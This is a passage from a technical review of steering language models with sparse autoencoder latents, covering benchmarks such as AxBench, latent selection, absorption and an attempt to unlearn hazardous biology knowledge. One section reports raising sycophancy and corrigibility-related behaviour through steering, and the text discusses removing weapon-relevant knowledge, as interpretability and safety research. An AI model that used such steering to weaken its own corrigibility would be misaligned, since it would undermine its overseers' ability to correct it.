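Taking the concepts from SAE labels can put the SAEs at a disadvantage, even though the dictionary is supposed to contain a latent for each concept. If a label is wrong, the supervised methods still learn the concept it names, because a language model wrote their training examples to fit the label, but the SAE latent used for steering represents something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels lean towards individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and they attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to this.

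Later work suggests that the choice of latents explained a large part of the earlier weak SAE results. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports nearly three times the earlier SAE score on the 9B model after choosing latents by their effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen used another way of choosing and labelling latents and came close to LoRA, but still fell short of prompting.

AxBench also allowed only one latent per concept. If an SAE has split gambling into separate latents for casinos, poker and lotteries, each latent carries only part of the concept, whereas difference-in-means picks up everything that differs between the two sets of examples. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) lists many methods that use labelled examples to combine several latents into one direction. These methods may well steer better, but their success would show that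 the dictionary's latents are useful to combine, which is a weaker claim than that a single labelled latent is a causal variable.

No SAEs were available for the instruction-following version of the 2B model, so Wu and colleagues used ones that Google DeepMind had trained on the base model. This mismatch could have hurt the latents, but there's little sign of it in the scores. The latents averaged 0.164 on the 2B model and 0.166 on the 9B model, where the mismatch didn't arise. Difference-in-means, which doesn't use an SAE, also scored about the same on both models, at 0.238 and 0.240.

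Papers disagree about how AxBench sets the strength of an edit. Jørgensen and Hansen say it uses one value for all latents, which would have been a serious handicap, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for each concept. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that tuning the strength for each concept can hide how sensitive a method is to it. Every method that adds a direction got the same tuning, so the tuning can't explain why latents lost to difference-in-means. If anything, it helped latents against prompting, which has no strength to tune.

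The most common objection is that prompting is not a fair comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers trained these models to follow instructions, and the AxBench prompt instructs the model to do what the judge will look for. The scores are consistent with this objection. Prompting rose from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, presumably because the larger model follows instructions better, while the latents and difference-in-means didn't improve. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reproduced the prompting result on the 9B model, with a score of 1.079 and prompts that averaged 93 tokens.

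Whether the objection holds depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants a chatbot to mention casinos has no reason to exclude prompting, the method that works best, just because the model was trained to follow prompts. For testing whether a latent is a causal variable, difference-in-means is a more informative comparison. A prompt also works by changing activations, possibly including the latent's, so it doesn't provide a competing explanation of what happens inside the model. Difference-in-means makes the same kind of edit as latent steering at the same layer and differs only in where the direction comes from. A random direction of the same length would also be a useful control, but AxBench's ranking doesn't include one.

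SAEs don't need a list of concepts in advance, an advantage that steering scores don't measure. Wu and colleagues note that supervised methods do need one, although new concepts are easy to add. They built training data for all 16,000 concepts in one Gemma Scope list, which itself came from an SAE, and used the data to train a supervised dictionary the same size as an SAE's.

### Mathematical reasoning and the word "Since"

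Latents have done better against simple directions on some tasks with checkable answers. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered the base versions of Gemma 2 on four sets of mathematical word problems. To find a latent for reasoning, he compared the most active latents at the last token of the prompt with and without eight worked examples before the question, and kept those that were among the most active only with the examples. The simple direction he compared it with was the average difference between the activations at that token with and without the examples.

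A constant push made the model write "Since Since Since", so Xie let the strength fade as the answer went on. At step $t$, counting from zero, it was

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1 + \omega t}\right)^k$$

With a starting strength of 400, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the strength falls to 50 by the third token. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the last number in the answer was correct. For "Opening word", Xie started the answer with "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B) and did not steer the model.

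| Model and test | Unsteered | Mean difference | One latent | Opening word | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GSM8K | 5.8 | 12.1 | 16.8 | 16.4 | 27.2 |
| 2B, ASDiv | 49.1 | 46.1 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 60.9 |
| 2B, MAWPS | 56.3 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 66.8 | 79.6 |
| 2B, SVAMP | 39.6 | 40.3 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 48.3 |
| 9B, GSM8K | 22.3 | 53.4 | 49.1 | 48.7 | 69.6 |
| 9B, ASDiv | 72.7 | 70.5 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 82.3 |
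| 9B, MAWPS | 80.2 | 79.7 | 82.1 | 81.6 | 94.7 |
| 9B, SVAMP | 64.7 | 54.5 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 80.6 |

The latent beat the mean difference in seven of the eight comparisons, in some by more than ten points. The order is the same in every comparison under a more lenient count, which accepts the right number anywhere in the answer. These are single runs, and Xie tuned the fading separately, getting his best result with $k = 3$ on GSM8K and $k = 4$ on SVAMP, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a difference.

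The column for the opening word never differs from the latent's column by more than 1.1 points, and Xie concludes that steering with the latent resembles adding a guiding word. Steering with the mean difference made the 9B model begin with "First". Starting the answer with "First" by hand gave 53.9 per cent on GSM8K and 55.6 per cent on SVAMP, close to the 53.4 and 54.5 per cent from steering. The difference between the two directions on the larger model therefore seems to come mostly from whether the answer starts with "to" or "First", and which word works better depends on the test.

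This makes it doubtful that the latent represents reasoning. The push is strongest on the first token and soon becomes small. That is enough to choose an opening word, and the model then continues as it would after that word without steering. The latent does affect the output, but a label like "mathematical reasoning" would greatly overstate what it controls.

Xie also tested formatting on the instruction-following 9B model, without giving it the formatting instruction. Steering with the mean difference produced valid JSON, a structured data format, in 97.6 per cent of cases. Three latents with labels about JSON produced it in 43.9, 25.6 and 0 per cent, and adding the word "JSON" to the prompt gave 67.1 per cent. For lowercase text, the mean difference was slightly ahead, at 95.6 per cent against 92.2 for the better of two latents. For uppercase text, a latent did best at 81.6 per cent, against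 65.5 for the mean difference and 70.1 for asking in the prompt. Latents and the mean difference performed mostly equally across ten languages. No latent stood out for making the model include a particular word.

In these tests, the labels were poor predictors of which latents would steer well. The best latent for uppercase text had a label about rules and conditions in user agreements, and the two for lowercase text had labels with no apparent link to lowercase. Contracts often print clauses in capitals, so the uppercase result makes sense in hindsight, but few people would have predicted it from the label. The JSON latents had labels that matched the task, but steering with them mostly failed.

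### Using latents to improve a simple direction

Latents and simple directions can also work together. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, started from the idea that a difference-in-means direction picks up noise from its examples, such as topics that happen to be more common on one side. Their method has four steps:

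1. Encode activations with and without the concept to get latent values.
2. Rank the latents by how far apart their two averages are relative to their variance, and select the top $k$.
3. Multiply the values of the selected latents by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100, decode, and add the reconstruction error back.
4. Compute the difference-in-means from the altered activations.

The algebra shows what this does. Multiplying a latent's value by $m$ adds $(m-1)z_j d_j$ to the activation, so the ordinary direction $v$ turns into

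$$v' = v + (m-1)\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \left(\bar{z}_j^{\,+} - \bar{z}_j^{\,-}\right) d_j$$

where $\bar{z}_j^{\,+}$ and $\bar{z}_j^{\,-}$ are the latent's average values with and without the concept. Nothing is removed from $v$. The method adds a weighted sum of decoder directions, which dominates when $m$ is large. The result is closer to steering with many latents at once than to cleaning a vector.

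On Llama 3.1 8B, this method improved on plain difference-in-means for all six concepts. The success rate is the increase in the share of 50 answers that show the behaviour. It rose from 20 to 36 per cent for left-leaning political speech, from 18 to 24 for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and from 28 to 30 for corrigibility (willingness to let people modify the model). The abstract puts the gains at 4 to 16 per cent, but the gain for corrigibility is only 2 points. There was almost no gain on Gemma 2 2B, where three concepts improved by 2 to 4 points, two stayed the same and one got worse.

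Each concept was tested with 50 answers, so a difference of 2 points is a single answer. Zhao and colleagues also tried 35 combinations of $k$ and $m$ on Llama, while the plain direction has neither setting, so the SAE version had many more chances to do well. Unless the vectors are rescaled to the same length, $v'$ is also longer than $v$, so the same range of strengths has a stronger effect. The gain of eight answers on political speech is harder to attribute to chance than the other gains. Another experiment gives the method some support, since amplifying the latents outside the top $k$ generally lowered the success rate, although in some cases it made little difference.

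*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) helps separate the contribution of sparse latents from that of optimisation. It steered answers towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a teaching scheme that ranks kinds of thinking from remembering facts to creating something new. Optimising sparse latents gave the best AxBench-style score on five of the six levels. For "understand", it scored 0.950, against 0.907 for optimisation without sparse latents and 0.752 for a simple difference-in-means direction, so most of the improvement over the simple direction at this level came from optimisation. For "evaluate", the scores with and without sparse latents were almost the same, at 1.399 and 1.389.

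### Comparisons from 2026

In the broadest recent comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reached much the same conclusion about prompting as AxBench, but examined side effects more thoroughly. They tested 23 methods on the same 500 concepts, again with Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each method expressed the concept and its effect on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and the refusal of harmful requests. As a control, they included a difference-in-means direction computed after shuffling the examples, so that it was unrelated to the concept.

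None of the activation methods, including SAE latents, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage overall. Stronger steering generally came with larger side effects. Methods that learn their edit by training tended to offer a better trade-off than those that don't, which include SAE latents and difference-in-means. Yang and colleagues still see a use for activation steering because one can increase its strength gradually, which isn't possible with a prompt.

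Prompting is no longer the best method by AxBench score alone. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes an activation edit that learns to imitate the effect of a prompt and varies its strength from token to token. It outscored prompting at layer 20 of both Gemma models, although its answers on the smaller one were noticeably less relevant to the instruction. The method in *Beyond Steering Vector* learns a path through activation space for each concept. With one fixed setting for all concepts, it scored about 1.0 on the 2B model, compared with about 0.7 for prompting in AxBench.

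Editing activations can evidently steer a model as strongly as a prompt can, so the low SAE scores don't reflect a limit of activation steering in general. They are probably low because steering with a latent adds one fixed direction that the SAE learned in order to reconstruct activations, whereas both successful methods learn edits specifically for steering.

*Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which combines the same three ratings, also reports zero scores at every strength for nine of its ten latents. The exception was a latent for references to JSON. The latents almost never produced text that was both coherent and about the concept. Directions from a rival method, HARP, did introduce the concept, with an average concept relevance of 0.78, but their combined score was only 0.20 because the steering was often strong enough to spoil the answer. Ten concepts is a small sample, and the two methods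 used different ranges of strength because their units differ.

Most of this evidence comes from the 2024 Gemma 2 model family and one suite of SAEs. Newer SAEs might do better, but researchers who just need a working steering direction already seem to be using other methods. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (November 2026) chooses difference-in-means over SAE steering, on the grounds that SAE steering is harder to evaluate and "has not shown a clear advantage in comparable settings".

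## Choosing a latent: what it responds to and what it causes

SAE training rewards only good reconstruction, so a latent can detect a concept even if amplifying the latent doesn't make the model express that concept. The effect of amplification depends on how later layers use the latent's decoder direction.

### Input and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* describes a latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B that is active on the word "primary". Strongly amplifying it after the prompt "She saw a" made the model write "school school school". The latent seems to indicate that the current word is "primary", and the model then predicted the word that usually follows. A latent for "hair" in layer 22 worked much better for steering. At a moderate strength, the model wrote about a girl in the crowd with messy hair. It repeated "hair" over and over only at a high strength.

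The researchers call latents like the one for "primary" input features, because they mainly reflect the text the model has read. Latents like the one for "hair" are output features, because they mainly push the model towards certain words. To tell them apart, the researchers use the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every possible next token. The 20 highest-scoring tokens are those the latent would promote most if it acted on the output directly, with no layers in between.

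The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. It was 0.82 for the "primary" latent and 0 for the "hair" latent. The output score requires an intervention:

1. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".
2. Raise the latent's value by 10 times the largest value that any latent has on that prompt.
3. Among the 20 tokens, find the one that now ranks highest in the model's prediction, and record its rank $r$ and probability $p$.
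4. Calculate $(1 - r/|V|)\,p$, where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
5. Subtract the value of the same expression without the edit.

The last step makes little difference on a neutral prompt, where the 20 tokens start out very unlikely, so a single run of the model is enough, taking about six seconds per latent on one graphics processor. The rank hardly matters either, because at most 100 of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary can have a probability of 0.01 or more, and for those tokens the factor in front of $p$ is above 0.999. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that the model's next token is the one the latent promotes best. It was 0.81 for the "hair" latent and 0.000005 for the "primary" latent.

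The score favours latents that promote individual words. A latent that made the text more formal would spread its effect over many words and could score low even if it steered well. The score also doesn't depend on the label, so a latent can score highly while promoting words unrelated to its label.

The researchers calculated both scores for 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The reverse was true in the last third, and most latents in the layers between scored low on both. The few latents that scored high on both often promoted words that commonly accompany the ones they respond to. One for "contact" made the model write "lenses", and one for "entered" made it write "into", much as the "primary" latent led to "school".

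### What filtering by output score gains

To test whether the output score predicts how well a latent steers, the researchers had the steered models continue 50 neutral openings and counted how often the latent's 20 tokens appeared. The tokens appeared 0.5 to 0.6 times per continuation across all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 times across latents with an output score of at least 0.9. Dropping the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. Filtering by score also helped within the later layers alone, so the improvement doesn't come only from selecting latents in late layers.

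This test is nearly circular, because the same 20 tokens define both the output score and what counts as success. AxBench is a better test, since its judge rates answers against the latent's label. The table shows average steering scores on the instruction-following Gemma 2 9B.

| Latents kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as AxBench published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
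| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper gets its headline gain of two to three times by comparing the bottom row with AxBench's published scores. Within the new run, the best filter multiplied the unfiltered score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Much of the headline gain at layer 31 was therefore present before filtering.

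The new run used different instructions, a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and a different order of averaging. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings, then averages over answers. The new run averaged each rating over answers first, then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Under AxBench's method both answers score zero, so the average is zero. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Because averaging first can raise the score but never lower it, the filtered latents' scores can't safely be compared with AxBench's published figures for supervised methods, such as 0.602 for LoRA at layer 20.

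AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so filtering out a latent also removes its concept from the average. The higher score therefore shows that the output score can predict which latents will steer, but not that better latents exist for the removed concepts. There could be many such concepts, since a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of the randomly sampled latents.

### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

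Jørgensen and Hansen, whose reanalysis of AxBench appeared in May 2026, started from labelled text instead. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen used these tags to choose and label latents together:

1. They took posts from eleven forums, on subjects from cooking to law.
2. For every latent and post, they calculated the share of tokens on which the latent was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they counted this as a prediction that the post had a given tag. They tried thresholds from 5 to 95 per cent.
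3. They scored every pairing of a latent with a tag by how well the predictions matched the real tags.
4. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001.
5. They kept the 50 best remaining pairs.

The score in the third step is a calibrated version of F1, a standard measure that is high only if a classifier finds most of the tagged posts and raises few false alarms:

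$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ counts the tagged posts on which the latent is active, $FN$ the tagged posts on which it is inactive, and $FP$ the untagged posts on which it is active. With $w = 1$ this is ordinary F1, which tends to be higher for common tags. The weight corrects for this by treating every tag as if it appeared on the same share of posts, $\pi_0$, instead of its real share, $\pi$. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1 per cent of posts, the weight $w$ on each false positive is then about 10. This favours latents that are seldom active on other topics.

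They steered the instruction-following Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, with a separate strength for each latent. They had tuned the pipeline on layer 32 with seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums are a cleaner test. On several forums, the latents came close to AxBench's score for LoRA. Prompting was still better. Prompting also scored higher with the tags than with the labels of random latents from Neuronpedia, possibly because tags name simpler concepts. That may also explain part of the latents' improvement.

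The latents had mostly caught up with prompting on the concept rating, but they still scored lower on fluency and following the instruction. The better answers were odd but usable. With a latent for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" as "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge also rated some successes as failures. With an ornithology latent turned up, the model described Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird that grew up among finches and sparrows, and the judge rated the concept as absent.

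Removing the output score from the pipeline reduced performance only slightly. This is surprising given AxBench, where the latents that best detected a concept steered no better than those matched by label. It also means that choosing a good latent does not always require an intervention. Even without the output score, the latents the pipeline selected steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so the pipeline finds better latents as well as better labels.

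The two results are compatible because the methods chose latents differently. AxBench started with a concept and used the latent that detected it best, even if that latent was a poor detector. Jørgensen and Hansen compared all latents with all tags and kept the pairs that matched best. Their pipeline therefore keeps concepts that have a good latent, whereas a user normally starts with a concept, such as tenancy law, that may lack one. Their scores measure how well a latent can steer when it closely matches a topic, but not how often a topic chosen in advance has such a latent. The method's success may also depend on the model or its SAEs, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with latents from Llama Scope.

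### Predicting the effect of an edit

Many other methods pick latents using correlation, differences in average activity, or a classifier. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why none of these methods can, in general, establish what editing a latent will do.

In a small example of theirs, an activation has two entries that are always equal, and the model's output is the second one. The output is higher by 1 whenever the first entry is, so a probe fitted to the first entry predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1. But raising the first entry alone doesn't change the output. Ordinary data can't reveal this, because the two entries never vary separately.

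Editing a latent can take a model into the same kind of unexplored territory, because it moves the activation along one direction while everything else stays fixed. Guo and colleagues prove that if the average edit does not lie entirely within the range of variation in the observed activations, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The proof allows for a broad class of possible models. Knowledge of the actual model removes the ambiguity, because one can calculate its gradient, the slope of the output with respect to every entry of the activation. The predicted effect is then

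$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x)^{\top}\, \nabla F(x)\big]$$

where $F$ is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer, $\Delta(x)$ is the vector that the edit adds, and the average runs over prompts. This takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

They compared this prediction with a linear probe's on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and simple arithmetic. They chose latents on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. For small steering steps, the measured effect matched the gradient's prediction almost exactly and was typically less than 1 per cent of the effect the probe implied.

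They also ablated single latents to test whether the gradient and the probe correctly predicted if the answer would become more or less likely. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient was right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe's figures are below the 50 per cent expected from guessing partly because predictions of no change count as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a latent that is active only on earlier tokens. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about 30 to 37 per cent of the probe's predictions were zero or negligible even though the gradient predicted an effect. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem but still predicted effects that were too large.

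The gradient was also better for choosing latents. Across 28 combinations of model and task, it identified the candidate with the largest steering effect 16 times, compared with three times for the discovery statistic that had produced the candidates and once for the probe.

However, a gradient describes only small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered at the latent's highest observed value, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect almost every time. At five times that value, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents. The method is therefore better suited to ablation and moderate edits than to edits like the Golden Gate clamp, which set a latent to ten times its maximum. Even ablation can be too large a change for the gradient to predict accurately. In another of their toy examples, the activation $x$ is 0 or 2 equally often and the output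 is $x^2/4$. Setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 0.5 on average, exactly as the probe predicts, whereas the gradient predicts a drop of 1.

A latent can have a large effect without representing the answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that the discovery statistic ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, so that latent had been lowering the probability of the right answer. Guo and colleagues chose this example as an illustration after seeing the results.

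### Latents that predict errors without correcting them

The gap between association and effect matters when using latents to correct a model's mistakes. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (October 2026) examined this on multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, using Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. Latents carried information about errors. Classifiers using up to 1,000 latents at the last token of the prompt distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.715.

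A latent can predict errors merely because it responds to the letter of the correct option, the prompt template, the order of the options or the topic, any of which can coincide with a higher error rate. The researchers measured all four and rejected latents that ranked above the 80th percentile on any of them. This filter and other requirements, such as evidence from at least two datasets, reduced 81,304 candidates to 2,205. From the best 300 they picked 55, mostly latents whose decoder directions pointed consistently towards either the letter of the correct answer or that of the strongest wrong answer.

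They edited one latent at a time, on questions where it was especially active. They set it to zero, set it to its mean, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. As controls, they used random latents that were active on the test questions. The margin in the table is the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong letter.

| Where and what they edited | Edits | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Average size of change in margin |
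|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, selected latents | 21,110 | 16 | 17 | 0.158 |
| Question, random latents | 15,150 | 1 | 9 | 0.135 |
| Options, selected latents | 20,170 | 19 | 19 | 0.216 |
| Options, random latents | 13,395 | 7 | 4 | 0.159 |
| Last token, selected latents | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Last token, random latents | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |

When applied to the question and the options, edits to the selected latents corrected 0.189 per cent of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058 per cent for random latents. The difference is statistically clear but of no practical use, since the same edits corrected 35 wrong answers and spoiled 36 right ones. The 35 corrections came from only 14 latent-question pairs, each tested with five edits. At the last token, the selected latents had less effect on the margin than random ones.

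On the question and the options, the size of the effect rose steadily with the strength of the edit in only 52 per cent of combinations. The direction of the effect was also unstable. For the same question, a latent that favoured the correct answer under one template or order of options did not reliably do so under another.

For comparison, they adapted HalluSAE, a published method that picks latents for detecting false answers. Its latents changed the margin by 1.76 on average, more than ten times as much as the selected latents at the same token. But 95.5 per cent of the HalluSAE latents failed the check for uninteresting explanations wherever the method had used them. Editing the HalluSAE latents corrected 5 answers and made 9 correct answers wrong. These latents were active on a median of 58 per cent of examples, compared with about 0.13 per cent for the selected latents. So a latent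 can predict errors and strongly affect the answer without representing what went wrong.

### The same latent in different contexts

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, from July 2026, measured how much a latent's effect varies from prompt to prompt. The researchers took up to 64 contexts in which a latent was active, removed it from the SAE's reconstruction in each one and recorded the change in the model's score for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one long vector of changes per context. If the latent always does the same thing, the vectors point the same way, and the average cosine similarity between them,

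$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i^{\top} v_k,$$

is close to 1. Here $v_i$ is the vector for context $i$, scaled to length 1, and $n$ is the number of contexts.

They used three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The Matryoshka SAE in the table is a TopK variant that learns small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The latents studied help determine which country the model places a city in, so one might expect their effects to be fairly constant.

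| SAE | Latents with enough contexts | One shared direction | A small set of directions | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 6,620 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 718 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 1,211 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 latents had one shared direction. Another 26 had effects that reversed between contexts or formed several clusters.

The researchers also looked at latents that were active in at least 90 per cent of the examples of a task such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Of 239 such cases, three had one shared direction and three had a small set of directions. The effects of such latents on the vocabulary are bound to vary, because the right word changes from prompt to prompt. Ablating them could still reduce accuracy. On a task that required looking up which word went with a given pair of words, ablating nine of them together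 in the TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while ablating nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

Variation is harder to justify in latents for countries, but the test is strict. It compares changes across the whole vocabulary, so a latent whose removal reliably made "France" less likely could fail because its small effects on thousands of other tokens differed. The edits also removed latents at their natural values, whereas a strong clamp might have a more uniform effect. More than 25 of these latents may therefore be able to steer a model. But the results show that the full effect of an edit on one prompt poorly predicts its effect on another, which also limits the output score because it relies on a single neutral prompt.

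### Interpretability scores and AI agents

There is little evidence on whether easily interpretable latents also steer well, and it is mixed. If they did, users could choose latents by how well their labels score. Jørgensen and Hansen cite Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), who found a modest positive correlation between interpretability and usefulness for steering, clearest in JumpReLU SAEs with low L0. In their own comparison, Jørgensen and Hansen found little difference in steering between SAEs with high and low L0. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* cites Paulo and colleagues (2024), who found a weak negative correlation, on average, between the quality of labels based on activations and the latents' causal role.

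*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) tests AI agents on choosing latents. In each task, an agent received a description of a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and had to find the best latent for it among the 131,072 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The agent could write test passages and see which latents were active on them. Ten agents attempted each of the 20 tasks three times, and the researchers compared their choices with reference latents that human experts had picked.

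One score measured how well a latent's activity separated passages with the concept from passages without it, including misleading ones such as English text about Portugal. The best agent, which used Kimi K3, scored 92.9 out of 100, close to the experts' 98.9. The steering score measured how much more strongly the concept appeared in the model's answers than it did without steering or with a random direction of the same length, whichever baseline was higher. The best agent on this score, which used Grok 4.6, scored 31.5, while the experts' latents scored 57.8.

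The agents could not steer the model during their search, so they had to choose latents from activations alone. That probably explains part of the gap, but not necessarily all of it. For most concepts, the experts' latents also came from activation tests, and those tests used the passages that Tan and colleagues later used for scoring, which the agents could not see. Some agents also misread their own results. On the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 submitted a latent that had been more active on its English control sentence (4.50) than on its Portuguese one (3.81), and steering with it produced no Portuguese.

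Others used the available evidence well. On the cat task, Claude Opus 5 considered a latent that was strongly active on sentences about cats. It then tested the latent on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", found it active on both, and rejected it after concluding that it detected the letters "cat".

Even when read correctly, a latent's activations don't determine how well it steers, so choosing the most active latent can miss a better one. The latent GPT-5.6 Sol chose for Portuguese was only weakly active on Portuguese text, ranking 643rd in the dictionary on average, while the experts' choice ranked 13th. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol's choice steered slightly better, scoring 88.8 compared with 85.0.

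## Suppressing or amplifying a behaviour: what is missed and what is damaged

Even a well-chosen latent may capture only part of a behaviour (a failure of completeness), and editing it can cause unintended changes (a failure of isolation).

### Splitting and absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied incompleteness on a task with an obvious right answer, naming the first letter of a word. Gemma 2 2B can do this, and a linear classifier can identify the letter from the model's activation at the word. Many Gemma Scope dictionaries also contain latents that seem to stand for a first letter.

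Sometimes a concept is spread over several latents, which researchers call splitting. One dictionary, for example, had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". Splitting happens more often in larger dictionaries, but it is manageable here because both latents are easy to recognise and one can edit them together.

Absorption is harder to spot. In a dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 appeared to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short". Latent 1085, which responded to variants of "short", was active instead.

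The sparsity penalty favours this arrangement, as with the latents for pigs and mammals. Suppose the activation at "short" is $s + w$, where $s$ is a direction for "starts with S", $w$ is a direction for the word itself, and both have length 1 and are at right angles. The SAE can rebuild this activation in two ways:

$$s + w = 1 \cdot s + 1 \cdot w \qquad \text{or} \qquad s + w = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{s+w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

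With separate latents, two are active and their values add up to 2, while a merged latent is active alone with a value of 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good, so the merged version has a lower loss whether the penalty counts active latents or sums their values. The SAE can still use its general S latent for other words. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the broader feature switched off whenever the narrower one was present.

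Absorption can make one edit incomplete and another too broad. If the "short" latent has absorbed the "starts with S" feature, ablating the "starts with S" latent does nothing at the word "short", because its value there is already zero. Ablating the "short" latent removes both the word and its first letter.

Chanin and colleagues checked that the model used the letter information in latent 1085. They prompted Gemma to name the first letter of "short" and ablated the active latents one at a time. Ablating 1085 hurt the answer far more than ablating any other latent. After they removed the component of its decoder direction that pointed along the classifier's S direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The S component made up about a fifth as much of latent 1085's direction as of the main S latent's, but latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar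 amount along the S direction.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, so training a bigger SAE does not fix it. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. *Tree SAE* (2026), which trains SAEs to learn hierarchies of features, still uses the same first-letter test to measure absorption.

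First letters are a convenient test because they can be checked against a dictionary of English words. Nobody has a comparable list for deception or dangerous knowledge, so it would be much harder to find the cases where a latent for either one fails to activate.

### Removing knowledge of hazardous biology

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models lose knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The first-generation Gemma 2B answered 44 per cent correctly, but some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses, so the researchers kept only the 172 questions it got right in all 24 orders of the four options.

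They first edited a single latent that was active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation, changing it only on tokens where it was active. The test question asked why captive bats harbour less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people, and the correct answer was A. With the latent set to zero, the model still gave A a probability above 0.99, and clamping it to −5 changed little. Between −10 and −15, A began to lose probability to C, and by about −20 the model gave C a probability above 0.99.

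The highest value of this latent on the WMDP-Bio text was 10.88, so clamping it to −20 set it almost twice as far below zero as it ever rose above zero on that text. Such a clamp steers the model away from a topic, and its effect gives little reason to think that the latent held the knowledge. The model's confidence in C also suggests steering, since a model that had simply lost the fact should have been unsure. Over all 24 orders of the options, the model was wrong 19 times, about as often as if it had guessed. For other latents and questions, the number of wrong answers ranged from 2 to 24.

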